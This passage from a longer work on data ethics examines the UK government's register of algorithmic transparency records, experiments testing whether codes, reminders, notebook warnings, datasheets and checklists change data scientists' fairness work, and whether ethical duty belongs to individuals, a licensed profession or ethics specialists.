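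Few data scientists make the decisions about ethics and privacy in their projects. The clearest exceptions are small teams that control their own product, such as those behind the chatbot and the screening tool. Elsewhere, data scientists can usually decide only whether to take part. One person left the labelling project, but it may have continued with somebody else.

There is also a case against giving the decision to one data scientist. One of Weaver's interviewees described a company that wanted the actors in its car advertisements classified by age, sex and race. The interviewee and a colleague both believed they were acting ethically, but they disagreed about using race. The interviewee thought it could help people of colour see advertisements in which they felt included. The colleague refused to use race in any model, for fear that the results might later be used to excuse discrimination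 in hiring actors.

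## What do the records of real projects show?

People who describe their own conduct to a researcher may remember it as better than it was. Project records have other faults, because the project's own staff usually write them, but outsiders can count them, read them and look for missing ones.

In Britain, outsiders can read the records that public bodies write about algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The records are in a public register on GOV.UK, the government's website. Companies do not have to contribute, so the register is much weaker evidence about ordinary commercial analytics than about government.

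### From seven records to more than 130

The government published the standard in November 2021, and public bodies largely ignored it while it was voluntary. According to Computer Weekly, the register held seven records in March 2024. That month the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported on the use of AI. Only eight of 32 organisations in its survey said that they were "always or usually compliant" with the standard. Even that may overstate compliance, because with seven records, at least one of the eight had published nothing unless some bodies had shared a record. It may have had no tool that the standard covered.

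The government made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, in phases from March. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, counted only 33 records in January 2025 (*Use of AI in Government*, 2025). The Government Digital Service reported 59 by May, 53 of them less than a year old (*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). Emran Mian, the most senior official in the technology department, told a House of Commons hearing in January 2026 that there were "something like 120".

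HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, which contain the government's replies to the committee, put the total at over 130 records in May 2026. The highest count is 136 records from 73 public bodies. It comes from *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated page by Tesseract, a private research group that copied every entry.

The register grew by seven or eight records a month between May 2025 and January 2026, but by only two or three a month over the next four months. Departments had promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year, and the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that they did. Growth may have slowed because departments had cleared the backlog, or because they were under less pressure after the deadline. The technology department now asks other departments twice a year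 to look for new tools.

### How many tools are missing

Nobody knows what share of the government's tools the register covers. In January 2026 an MP asked how many AI tools were in use across central government. The minister replied in February that no single mandated system counts them all (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, 2026). Mian told the January hearing that the register probably held most of the records it should, but was "not a complete list".

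The December 2025 milestone covered only the tools that departments had themselves identified nine months earlier. It also left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies and other organisations that run many public services with some independence from ministers. The Government Digital Service therefore overstates the milestone when it says it gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. A department that used ten relevant tools but recognised only four of them as relevant would meet the commitment in full by publishing four records.

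Deciding which tools are relevant takes judgement. The government's guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), requires a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or has "a significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect. A chatbot clearly qualifies, a data scientist's forecast of staff sickness probably does not, and a model that produces one chart in a briefing on benefit rules might or might not. The people who decide are often the people who would have to write the record.

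The Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject in March 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports that there were 125 records by then and that the technology department had admitted some expected ones were missing. The committee recommended that the department ensure all government bodies comply. In May the government agreed and marked the recommendation as "implemented", but in the same reply it called compliance "an ongoing effort" and confirmed that the completed set excludes arm's-length bodies. The government routinely accepts the committee's recommendations, and had accepted 569 of 613 in that parliamentary session.

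### What the entries describe

The number of records is also a poor guide to how many concern data scientists' work. The register's page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, gives a short description of each tool. The first fifty fall roughly into six groups, though a few could fit in more than one.

| Kind of tool | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and voice assistants | 11 | Answering exporters' questions |
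| Transcribing, summarising or drafting text | 11 | Transcribing judges' spoken decisions |
| Searching or sorting documents and records | 8 | Sorting incoming letters |
| Calculators, eligibility checks and advice | 7 | Estimating mortgage repayments |
| Checks, predictions and risk scores | 11 | Assessing the risk of fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit |
| Other | 2 | Simulating losses on a portfolio of export loans |

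These fifty are not a random sample, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the register. At least 22 of them mainly handle language, and several are products bought from a supplier. Only a handful resemble the models a data scientist would build to predict what people or organisations will do. One predicts how businesses in debt will respond to tax collectors, and another estimates the risk of poor care at health and care providers.

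A mortgage calculator and a model that looks for fraud among benefit claimants each count as one record. This weakens Tesseract's suggestion that the collection can show which parts of government are most transparent. The technology department and the Department for Work and Pensions have the most records, with six each, but one might have published all its tools and the other only a tenth. Some records do not describe a working tool. One begins "We are proposing an AI-driven system", and Mian pointed out that departments also retire old tools.

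A single record can be more useful than the total. Camden Council in London has published one for RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent. According to the Government Digital Service, the council uses the tool to find people who need support. The invented energy supplier also chose to use its list for support, but it recorded that choice in a brief that only its staff could read. Because Camden's statement is public, a tenant or councillor could challenge the council if it began to use the tool for evictions. The record does not prove that staff keep to the stated purpose, but outsiders can compare their conduct with it.

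### Published but uninformative

A record with a vague sentence in every box counts the same in the total as one that gives error rates for each age group, so somebody has to read the records to tell them apart.

Since February 2025, many Australian federal departments and agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. A year later, a team led by the University of Sydney checked how well they had complied. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from ADM+S, the research centre that published the study, reports that many agencies had failed to make their statements easy to find or meaningful to read. These agencies could still claim to have acted on transparency, but an ordinary citizen would have learned little from the statements.

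British records may well be better than Australian statements, because each covers one tool and follows a detailed template, while an Australian statement covers a whole agency. The Government Digital Service analysed its records in March 2026 to see whether they increase public understanding and trust. Its summary contains no results, only a statement that the work "provided insights". The Service had already changed the template in May 2025, partly to separate the data used to develop a model from the data the model processes in daily use. That distinction matters for checking bias, because a model can work well on its development data and badly on the data it processes in use.

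*Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI website, argues that openness can prevent harm. It cites the algorithm that estimated British exam grades in 2020, which favoured pupils at private schools, and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which generated false debts for people on benefits. It suggests that officials could have reduced some of the damage by sharing information and working with the public before launch. This is plausible, but a record published after a tool is in use comes too late to give early warning, though it can still help people complain.

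### Tools for detecting fraud

Secrecy is easiest to defend for tools that look for fraud, but these tools are also among the most likely to harm someone by mistake. Fraud and error cost the British government an estimated £55 billion to £81 billion a year. Yet only 11 records contained the word "fraud" in February 2026, according to Global Government Forum.

That count has the same weakness as keyword searches of job advertisements. Three of the first fifty descriptions on the register mention fraud, but one of those tools only drafts risk assessments for staff and does not accuse anyone. Another tool finds unusual values in businesses' VAT returns, and its description does not mention fraud, though catching it may be part of the tool's purpose.

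Departments may withhold information that would help fraudsters, and each department decides what to withhold with the help of central guidance. Mark Cheeseman, who heads the Public Sector Fraud Authority, defended this at the House of Commons hearing, arguing that a full list of checks would be a "guidebook" for criminals, especially if it revealed which checks the government does not make. He added that the authority publishes other documents, including a register of the data that public bodies share under the Digital Economy Act 2017.

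Cheeseman's argument is strong for withholding details such as the score that triggers an investigation, but weaker as a reason to publish nothing. Learning that a department had compared its model's false alarms among older and younger claimants would be of little use to a fraudster but quite useful to an honest claimant. The department also has its own motive for silence, because a published comparison might embarrass it. The entry on Universal Credit advances shows that a department can at least admit to using a fraud model.

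### Can a record stop a project?

A record shows that somebody described a tool, but not that anyone examined its risks carefully or that the answers made any difference. The government gets teams to publish records mainly by controlling their funding. According to the minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, the standard is a policy and not a law, but a team that requests a budget for a relevant tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds.

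The guidance of February 2025 is less strict. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, teams have to explain how they will meet the commitment only if their request is rated high risk or needs special approval. Those who answer "no" must give a reason, but this "will not lead to an automatic rejection". The government may have tightened the rule in the following year, or the minister may have described its strictest form. Either way, a team only has to make a promise to get the money. A data scientist who builds a model during working hours, with software the department already owns, may never have to make a request.

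Government is stricter about the risk of losing money to fraud. Cheeseman told the committee that every new initiative needs a written assessment of that risk, which the fraud authority and the Treasury look at together. People outside the team therefore read about the fraud risk, but they may never hear a data scientist's worries about privacy or bias.

The committee's chair mentioned one case in which the transparency standard may have changed an outcome. He said that the Department for Work and Pensions had withdrawn two fraud-detection systems because of worries about the standard, and that some such systems can disadvantage certain groups. If he was right, the prospect of having to describe the systems publicly was enough to end them. But the only evidence is his remark, made while asking a question, and Cheeseman replied that he could not speak about the case. The standard is a template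 with no pass mark, so the department may instead have withdrawn the systems because of a separate test for bias.

The hearing also covered 28 pilot schemes for sharing data under the Digital Economy Act, of which only four had become routine. Cheeseman said that some of the rest had been one-off exercises and that the benefits of others did not justify the staff and investment needed to continue. He did not mention privacy or unfair treatment as a reason for ending any of them.

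We cannot tell from these figures how often someone stopped a project before it started, because public registers mostly list tools that went ahead. If the hospital's data scientist had persuaded the clinic manager at their first meeting not to double-book patients, nobody would have built a model, and there would have been nothing to record.

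## Do codes, checklists, training and incentives change the work?

A project record cannot show whether a code or checklist changed anything, because nobody knows what the team would have done without it. Researchers can test this by giving a code or a warning to some people and not to others, then comparing their work. The experiments on data scientists and programmers are mostly small, and nearly all concern fairness, with little on privacy. They provide more evidence for the effect of better data, and of warnings that appear while someone is working, than for that of general statements of principle.

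### Reading a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. In each of 11 scenarios, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One scenario asked them to choose between taking data home on a personal hard drive and staying late at the office. Seven scenarios came from ethical questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four came from an older study of company codes.

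Participants read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of the company. About half read that its culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

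This null result shows less than it may seem to. Both groups had heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study measured only what the code added to that message. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. In the hard drive scenario, 147 of the 168 participants chose to stay at the office.

The groups were also too small to detect a modest effect. In the scenario about collecting user data, the closest to privacy, 56 per cent of those who saw the code chose the second of the two actions, compared with 42 per cent of the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 14-point gap runs from about −1 to +29 points, so the code might have had no effect or quite a large one. The gap was also among the largest in the 11 scenarios, and the largest of many gaps are usually due partly to chance.

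McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do after a few minutes' reading. They did not test a code that an employer writes into contracts, or one that a manager cites when refusing a client. But their result is evidence against the idea that reading a code is enough to change how staff decide. Several earlier experiments in other occupations found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, while others found no effect.

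One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran more cleanly whenever regulators were testing them. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned the scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software described in the scenario. Of the other 44 students, 12 had agreed, as had 42 of the 105 professionals, only one of whom mentioned the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking a decision to a notorious case may work better than a code. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway. They may also have recognised the scenario and known which answer looked bad.

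### Reminders, technical advice and better data

The largest experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of details found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university course and did the task as graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers then tested each program on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew.

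Chance put each engineer in one of four groups:

- The first group received training data with realistic gaps in who was included, as if a hospital had trained its attendance model only on patients who book online.
- The second received data without those gaps.
- The third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short paper, free of jargon, on methods of correcting for unrepresentative samples.

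The researchers also varied the engineers' incentives to perform well within each group. They tested the programs for discrimination by having them score pairs of people who differed only in sex.

Better data reduced bias the most. Cowgill and colleagues attribute about a third of the benefit to effort, because engineers with better data worked longer hours and responded more strongly to incentives. Extra work is more worthwhile with better data. Their short published summary gives no other effect sizes, so it does not show by how much the better data reduced bias.

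The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and three engineers predict 230, 250 and 270. Their average prediction is 10 points too low, and they are wrong by about 17 points on average. If a reminder makes them more careful, they might predict 245, 250 and 255. They are then wrong by only 10 points on average, but their average prediction is still 10 points too low. This would not put women at a disadvantage if predictions for men were also 10 points too low, but if only women's were, an employer using the predictions would still underrate women.

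Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the group given the paper produced worse programs than the group given only the reminder. A company that circulates a guide to fairness methods could therefore make its models worse if staff apply it only partly.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But men tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. A mixed team may therefore do better even if no member is less prone to bias.

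The researchers registered the experiment publicly, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The registry entry, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), appeared on 10 June 2019, about five weeks after the listed start date. The engineers worked alone on a set task, with no manager wanting a launch and no chance to question what the predictions were for. Still, the finding about data fits the example of the invented energy supplier, where a reminder to watch for bias would not have revealed the late cheques.

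### Checking only the results that look wrong

People also tend to check their work selectively. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, ran an experiment during the recruitment of researchers at a large international economic organisation. Candidates did a coding task in which a simple mistake was easy to make. The mistake led some of them, at random, to an expected result and others to a surprising one. Those with the surprising result were 20 per cent more likely to catch the mistake.

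The task did not involve ethics, but the habit matters for ethics too. If a model rates patients from a poor district as unreliable, a team that already believes this may accept the result and miss that the district's data are incomplete. Telling people to check anything suspicious would not help much, because the result would not look suspicious to them.

### Warnings in the notebook

A warning that appears whether or not a result is surprising might correct for this. Many data scientists work in computational notebooks, documents where they write and run code in blocks and see the output below each one. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) presents an extension for one popular notebook that notifies users when their code does something that could affect fairness, such as loading a table with a column for race.

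The Retrograde extension also keeps track of every version of the data. Data scientists often delete columns such as sex early on and give the changed table the same name as the original. By the time they have a model, nothing in the notebook connects its predictions to people's sex. Retrograde can trace each row back to the original table and report how well the model works for each group.

Harrison and colleagues asked 51 data scientists to build a model that would approve or refuse loans. Some saw the notifications throughout, some only at the end and some never. Compared with those who never saw them, the participants who saw them throughout:

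- were far less likely to use race or another legally protected characteristic to make predictions
- were more likely to fill in missing values than to delete everyone whose record had a gap
- ended up, as a group, with smaller differences between racial groups in how well the model worked
- were less comfortable about putting their model into use

None of the participants without Retrograde worked out by hand the key information in its notifications, though they all had the same data and could have done so. Some participants with the extension said they had made a change because of a notification.

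Harrison and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with the share of true cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × share found ÷ (precision + share found)

The energy supplier's first model found 75 per cent of true cases in both age groups, but its precision was 38 per cent for younger customers and 24 per cent for older ones. Its F1 scores were therefore 0.51 and 0.36. A notification comparing these scores would have revealed the problem before anybody thought to look for it.

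*Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* reports a smaller experiment of the same sort, in which 34 people had ten minutes to build a model from mortgage data with a simplified tool. One group saw only how accurate the model was. The other saw a warning whenever they selected a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnicity, and charts explaining the finished model. The group with warnings used significantly fewer sensitive characteristics, and its models had much smaller gaps in equal opportunity, meaning the difference between groups of applicants in the share of deserving applicants that the model approves. Participants found both versions about equally easy to use. The group with warnings rated the result as slightly less morally acceptable, but the difference was not significant.

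The second group received both the warnings and the charts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The number of sensitive characteristics is also a weak measure of fairness, worse than the gap between groups, because deleting a column leaves its proxies in the data.

*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning with a tool. Twelve data scientists each did two tasks: predicting credit risk, and predicting income to help a state government allocate housing benefit. In one condition, they had no help. In another, the notebook opened with a short story about discrimination in lending, including research in which 56 per cent of women applicants would have received an unfair offer. In the third, they could use Aequitas, a free toolkit that measures bias.

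Both the story and the toolkit, Aequitas, led to more responsible behaviour and fairer models, without loss of accuracy. Aequitas improved fairness more but took more mental effort, while the story motivated participants more. The story worked best on participants who could identify with the disadvantaged group. That is a weakness, because an analytics team may most need to think about the people it resembles least.

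Cowgill and colleagues and Harrison and colleagues ran controlled experiments on changing behaviour in responsible data science before Dong and colleagues, who believe theirs is the first. Dong and colleagues' 12 participants each did two tasks, which gave only 24 models to compare across three conditions, so one unusually careful participant could shift the result.

Participants who see one of these warnings, such as a notice about race, can guess what the researchers hope to see and may go along with it for an hour. Employees who see the same warning every day for a year may stop reading it, and nobody in these experiments used the tool for long enough to show whether that happens.

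### Datasheets and what people notice

Boyd (2020) tried harder to hide the purpose of the test. For her doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, she gave 23 people who work with or study machine learning an invented request from a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted a system to recognise faces on its security cameras and pick out repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". She supplied 171 photographs, about 71 per cent of them of men and 89 per cent of white people, and asked participants to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned the work.

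Boyd randomly assigned 11 participants to also receive a datasheet on the photographs. According to the datasheet, the photographs were mostly of white men, and the people in them had not necessarily consented to this use. Boyd did not mention ethics until the end of the interview that followed.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The recordings make it more believable, because ten of the 11 read at least part of the datasheet without being told to, and four raised their first ethical problem while reading it. One participant had been skipping through it and joking that parts of it did not matter, but after reading that nobody had analysed how the data might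 affect the people in the photographs, said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

Asking people directly worked even better. After Boyd asked whether they had noticed any ethical or legal problems, all but one participant had named at least one by the end. Most already had the knowledge but lacked a reason to bring it up. A manager could supply that reason by asking the question at each project meeting, though Boyd suspects that people who hear it too regularly would start answering "no" out of habit.

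Noticing a problem did not reliably lead participants to a remedy. Many worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about them. Participants had many ideas for fixing the unbalanced photographs, but the ideas conflicted. Some wanted the data to match the shops' customers, and others wanted it to match the US population. Two considered artificially darkening the skin in existing pictures, but one dropped the idea after remembering that faces differ in more than colour. Four participants suggested finding another data set, and all four had a datasheet.

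Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Participants may have been more likely than usual to think about race and policing, even without a datasheet, which would tend to narrow the gap between the groups.

### Checklists and box-ticking

The evidence on checklists instead concerns what practitioners want from them. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews, then two rounds of workshops in which participants commented on a draft checklist, marked the items that would be hard to carry out and described how their teams would use it.

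Most participants liked the idea of a checklist. They thought it could give time and standing to work that otherwise depended on a few determined individuals, and let people raise concerns without being labelled troublemakers. But several feared that teams would tick the boxes and believe they had made the system fair. One recalled that software developers had treated security checklists this way, and said "they were not good." Another warned that teams could easily game an item about whether they had met a numerical target.

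Madaio and colleagues therefore left numerical limits out of their checklist. They instead instructed teams to "scrutinize" a system's purpose for possible harms and to define their own criteria for fairness. The energy supplier's limit on the gap in false alarms is compatible with this approach, because the supplier's director chose it for one project, knowing what a false alarm would do to a customer. A limit in a general checklist would apply to projects its writers had never seen.

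Madaio and colleagues also draw on aviation, where checklists have a longer record. After several airliner crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks. The airlines had often taken the lists from the aircraft's manufacturer without adapting them to their own routines. In surgery, hospitals used checklists more and got better results when staff had helped design them. This supports involving data scientists in writing a checklist, but surgeons and pilots can say fairly precisely which actions are correct, which is often impossible in a dispute about fairness.

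A later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, examined how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work, because general-purpose resources can lack the detail a team needs. Neither study compared teams with and without a checklist, so neither can show whether the checklist made any system fairer. The case for Deon and similar tools is plausible, but none of these experiments tested them.

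### Does teaching last?

Teaching ought to have a more lasting effect than a notice on a screen, but it is harder to test. Dong and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues on *Value Cards*, a teaching kit in which people work through scenarios and weigh accuracy against fairness. Participants said afterwards that they felt more motivated to adopt responsible practices. People often say this after a class they enjoyed, and it is a poor guide to what they will do years later under deadline pressure.

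Among the larger experiments, the closest thing to training was the technical paper that Cowgill and colleagues used, and it worked only for the minority who understood it. A written paper is a poor substitute for a course, so this result is better evidence about circulating guidance than about teaching. It does suggest that a course should be judged by whether students can apply a method correctly, not by whether they have heard of it.

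A convincing test would follow graduates into their jobs. A university with more applicants than places on an ethics module could allocate the places by lottery, then give all the applicants the same flawed data set a few years later and see who spotted the flaw. Comparing graduates who chose the module with those who didn't would be misleading, because students who care about ethics are more likely to choose it. Even a good module might have little visible effect if graduates' employers never build ethics into the workflow, as was the case for one of Weaver's interviewees.

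### Knowledge, attention, materials, rewards and authority

The interventions differ in what they alter about a person's work, and the results differ accordingly.

| What changes | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reading the ACM code | McNamara and colleagues: no detectable difference in stated choices |
| Knowledge | A paper on correcting flawed data | Cowgill and colleagues: less bias among those who understood it, but most did not follow it |
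| Attention | A reminder about bias | Cowgill and colleagues: more accurate predictions, with little of the gain from lower bias |
| Attention | Notifications in a notebook | Harrison and colleagues: smaller gaps between groups and more doubt about the model |
| Attention | A story about unfair lending | Dong and colleagues: more responsible behaviour and fairer models |
| Materials | Better training data | Cowgill and colleagues: the largest reduction in bias |
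| Materials | A datasheet | Boyd: 7 of 11 people raised a problem unprompted, against 4 of 12 |
| Materials | A toolkit for measuring bias | Dong and colleagues: fairer models than with the story, but more mental effort |
| Rewards | Incentives to perform well | Cowgill and colleagues: a stronger response when the data were better |
| Authority | Power to delay or stop a project | Not tested in any of these experiments |

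Changes to materials have the strongest evidence, mostly because of one experiment with about 400 people. Changes to attention come next, particularly when the prompt concerns the data a person is working on. A general reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias, whereas Harrison and colleagues' notifications gave people a figure for the model they had just built and led them to change it. Changes to knowledge have the worst results, but they have also had the weakest tests, which were a few minutes with a code and one short paper.

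The effect of rewards is harder to judge because Cowgill and colleagues varied incentives for performance on the task, not for protecting people. The documentation targets in Deng and colleagues' review suggest that rewards can keep a routine going. Rewards may not improve the documents, though, since one of Madaio and colleagues' participants thought that product managers' incentives already encouraged them to appear to have done the right thing.

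Privacy is nearly absent from the table. McNamara and colleagues had one scenario about collecting user data, and some of Boyd's participants raised consent, but the notebook tools and the toolkit all address bias, perhaps because it is easier to measure. A researcher can calculate the gap between two groups' error rates, but can't calculate whether the hospital should have used its counselling notes. Data minimisation would be easier to test than most privacy duties. Researchers could show half of a group of data scientists a notice listing how much each column adds to the model's accuracy, then count how many columns each person in the group keeps.

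The experiments also recorded only what people said they would do, what they noticed and how their models performed on data sets that many researchers use for practice. They did not measure harm, and no applicant lost a loan because of these models. A smaller gap between groups on a test set probably means fewer unfair refusals, but only if a bank uses the model as built.

An organisation with many teams could get closer by introducing a review in half of them, chosen by lottery, and comparing complaints, wrong decisions and abandoned projects between the two halves a year later. The same design would suit the untested row of the table. The organisation could let data scientists in half the teams pause a project until a named manager had answered their written objection, while the other teams carried on as before. It would have to accept delays to some profitable projects, which may be one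 reason researchers have found it easier to study on-screen notices.

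## Who should carry the duty: the data scientist, a specialist or the organisation?

No one in the experiments on codes, reminders and checklists could delay or stop a project. An organisation that wanted to grant that power would first have to decide who should have it. Some writers put the duty on each data scientist, while others put it on a licensed profession, ethics specialists or the organisation itself.

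Carrying a duty can mean doing the work, such as checking a table for rows that identify someone, or answering for the result. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountable people must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a journalist, that can question and judge them. One person can therefore do the checking while another answers for it.

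### The data scientist

Data scientists handle the records and the model before anyone else does, so a problem they ignore may stay hidden until it hurts somebody. Thomas (2017), in *When Data Science Destabilizes Democracy and Facilitates Genocide*, argued that they are personally responsible, writing after a US Senate hearing on Russian propaganda that had reached 126 million Americans on Facebook. She accepted that data scientists may have little say over products, but said they can still ask questions, raise issues and apply for other jobs. She did not accept an employer's orders as an excuse, and cited a Volkswagen engineer who received three and a half years in prison for helping to write software that cheated emissions tests.

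The Volkswagen case is a good reason to refuse illegal work, but it is a weaker guide to a scheme like the hospital's double-booking, which might break no law. Thomas's example from Meetup, a site for finding local groups, is closer to everyday practice. Men showed more interest than women in technology events. An algorithm that learned from this could have recommended fewer of these events to women, so fewer women would have heard of them, and the next round of data would have shown even less interest from women. The team decided to design its algorithm to avoid this loop. It could do so because the choice was part of building the model, but data scientists seldom control what a model is used for.

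Data scientists may also lose their jobs by objecting. Thomas acknowledged that people feel trapped by a visa, a family or inexperience, but thought that they usually underestimate their options because demand for data scientists is high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects fast growth in these jobs, but that does little to help someone whose visa depends on their present employer. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, finds it unacceptable that the people affected should have to rely on developers' personal convictions to protect their privacy and other vital interests.

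A data scientist may also feel that refusing is pointless because a colleague will do the work instead. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for every colleague, and then nobody is responsible. To decide who is responsible, he asks whether someone's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted out of ignorance or under compulsion. People who had only unpleasant options are still responsible, but we have to judge them by the options they had.

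By these criteria, a data scientist who adds the counselling notes to the hospital's model is partly responsible, because they contribute to the misuse and know where the notes came from. The clinic manager who threatens them with discipline if they refuse is also partly responsible. Asking in writing whether callers expected this use is a small burden, so an employer can reasonably expect it of everyone. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice, so a safeguard that works only when people resign will often fail.

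### A licensed profession

A licence could make it easier for data scientists to refuse improper work. If certain work required a licence, and people lost theirs for breaking the profession's rules, a manager could not simply pass an improper job to another analyst, who would face the same penalty. Medicine is the usual model for such a profession. Mittelstadt compared it with AI development and found four differences, which apply to most data scientists too.

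Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies and their employees owe this duty mainly to shareholders. Mittelstadt argues that although hospitals also have budgets to meet, strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' health to do so. This difference in duty is the hardest to overcome. The hospital's data scientist works for the clinic manager and may never meet the patients the model could harm.

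Doctors have also had a long time to work out what good practice is, often after disasters. The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and Nazi human experiments led to the Nuremberg Code a century later. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never find out how their decisions affected anyone. A new profession's short history is a reason to expect its first rules to be poor, but it doesn't justify having no rules.

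Doctors can turn to ethics committees, professional boards and precedents when principles conflict. Developers have few proven equivalents, and people can agree on a word such as "fairness" while disagreeing about what it requires. Measures of fairness can conflict, as the energy supplier example showed, and a licensing board would still have to choose between them.

Finally, the medical profession can take away a doctor's living for breaking its rules, a power that computing societies lack. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that merely having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

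The voluntary certificates for data scientists partly address Mittelstadt's concern about accountability. But they do not require holders to put the interests of the people in the data first, and employers can ignore the certificates.

A compulsory licence for all data scientists would need a legal definition of their work. A definition broad enough to cover the hospital's attendance model might also stop an unlicensed accountant from fitting a trend line in a spreadsheet. Mittelstadt suggests starting with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He finds it odd that we license professionals who serve the public but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. His narrower licence is easier to defend, but it would not cover a company's routine analysis of its customers.

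### The ethics specialist

An organisation can employ a specialist whose main job is ethics. Data scientists are often short of time and untrained in law or social science, and they may be reluctant to find fault with their own models. A specialist who advises many teams can recognise a problem that is new to any one of them.

The British government announced such a role in the Government Digital Service's *What skills do you need for working in data ethics?* (2021). The service had surveyed 50 data and AI ethics professionals and held a workshop with 25 practitioners. It distinguished the skills of ethicists, who need to understand society and how technology affects it, from those of data scientists, who concentrate on delivering projects.

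Government Digital and Data's current role description, *Data and artificial intelligence ethicist*, lists four levels, from data and AI ethicist to head of data and AI ethics. Ethicists give advice, help teams apply good practice and mediate between parts of the organisation. They also help people to "ask questions, express concerns and discuss ethical dilemmas", so a junior data scientist with a worry would have somebody to approach.

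The government's skill ratings don't require ethicists to know more about data ethics and privacy than the data scientists they advise. A lead ethicist must reach practitioner level in that skill, the same as an ordinary data scientist, while a lead data scientist must be an expert. Lead ethicists must be experts in applied empathy and inclusivity and in communicating about ethics, and must know enough social science to challenge the assumptions behind data science projects. But the role description gives ethicists no power to approve or stop a project. The closest they come is the head ethicist's task of setting standards.

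Private employers use the job title more loosely. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* identified seven main occupations in 79 advertisements for AI ethics jobs published between March 2020 and March 2022.

| Occupation | Advertisements | Main work | Typical skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Research on fairness, privacy, safety and explaining models | Software engineering, analysis, writing |
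| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Impact assessments, research on company policy | Research methods, dealing with stakeholders |
| Data scientist | 10 | Building models and testing them for fairness and transparency | Programming, auditing models, impact assessment |
| Engineer | 8 | Building tools that check for bias and safety problems | Software development, safety design |
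| Manager | 7 | Bringing ethical practice into products, starting ethics programmes | Business sense, setting priorities |
| Director | 4 | Strategy for applying principles across the company | Leadership, building relationships |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpreting and applying policy, dealing with regulators | Knowledge of AI law and policy |

Technical researchers, data scientists and engineers account for 42 of the 79 posts, so an AI ethics specialist was more likely to be someone who tests models than a philosopher. The data scientist posts were ordinary data science jobs with added ethical duties, including interpreting regulations, so employers who filled them had not separated the specialist's role from the data scientist's.

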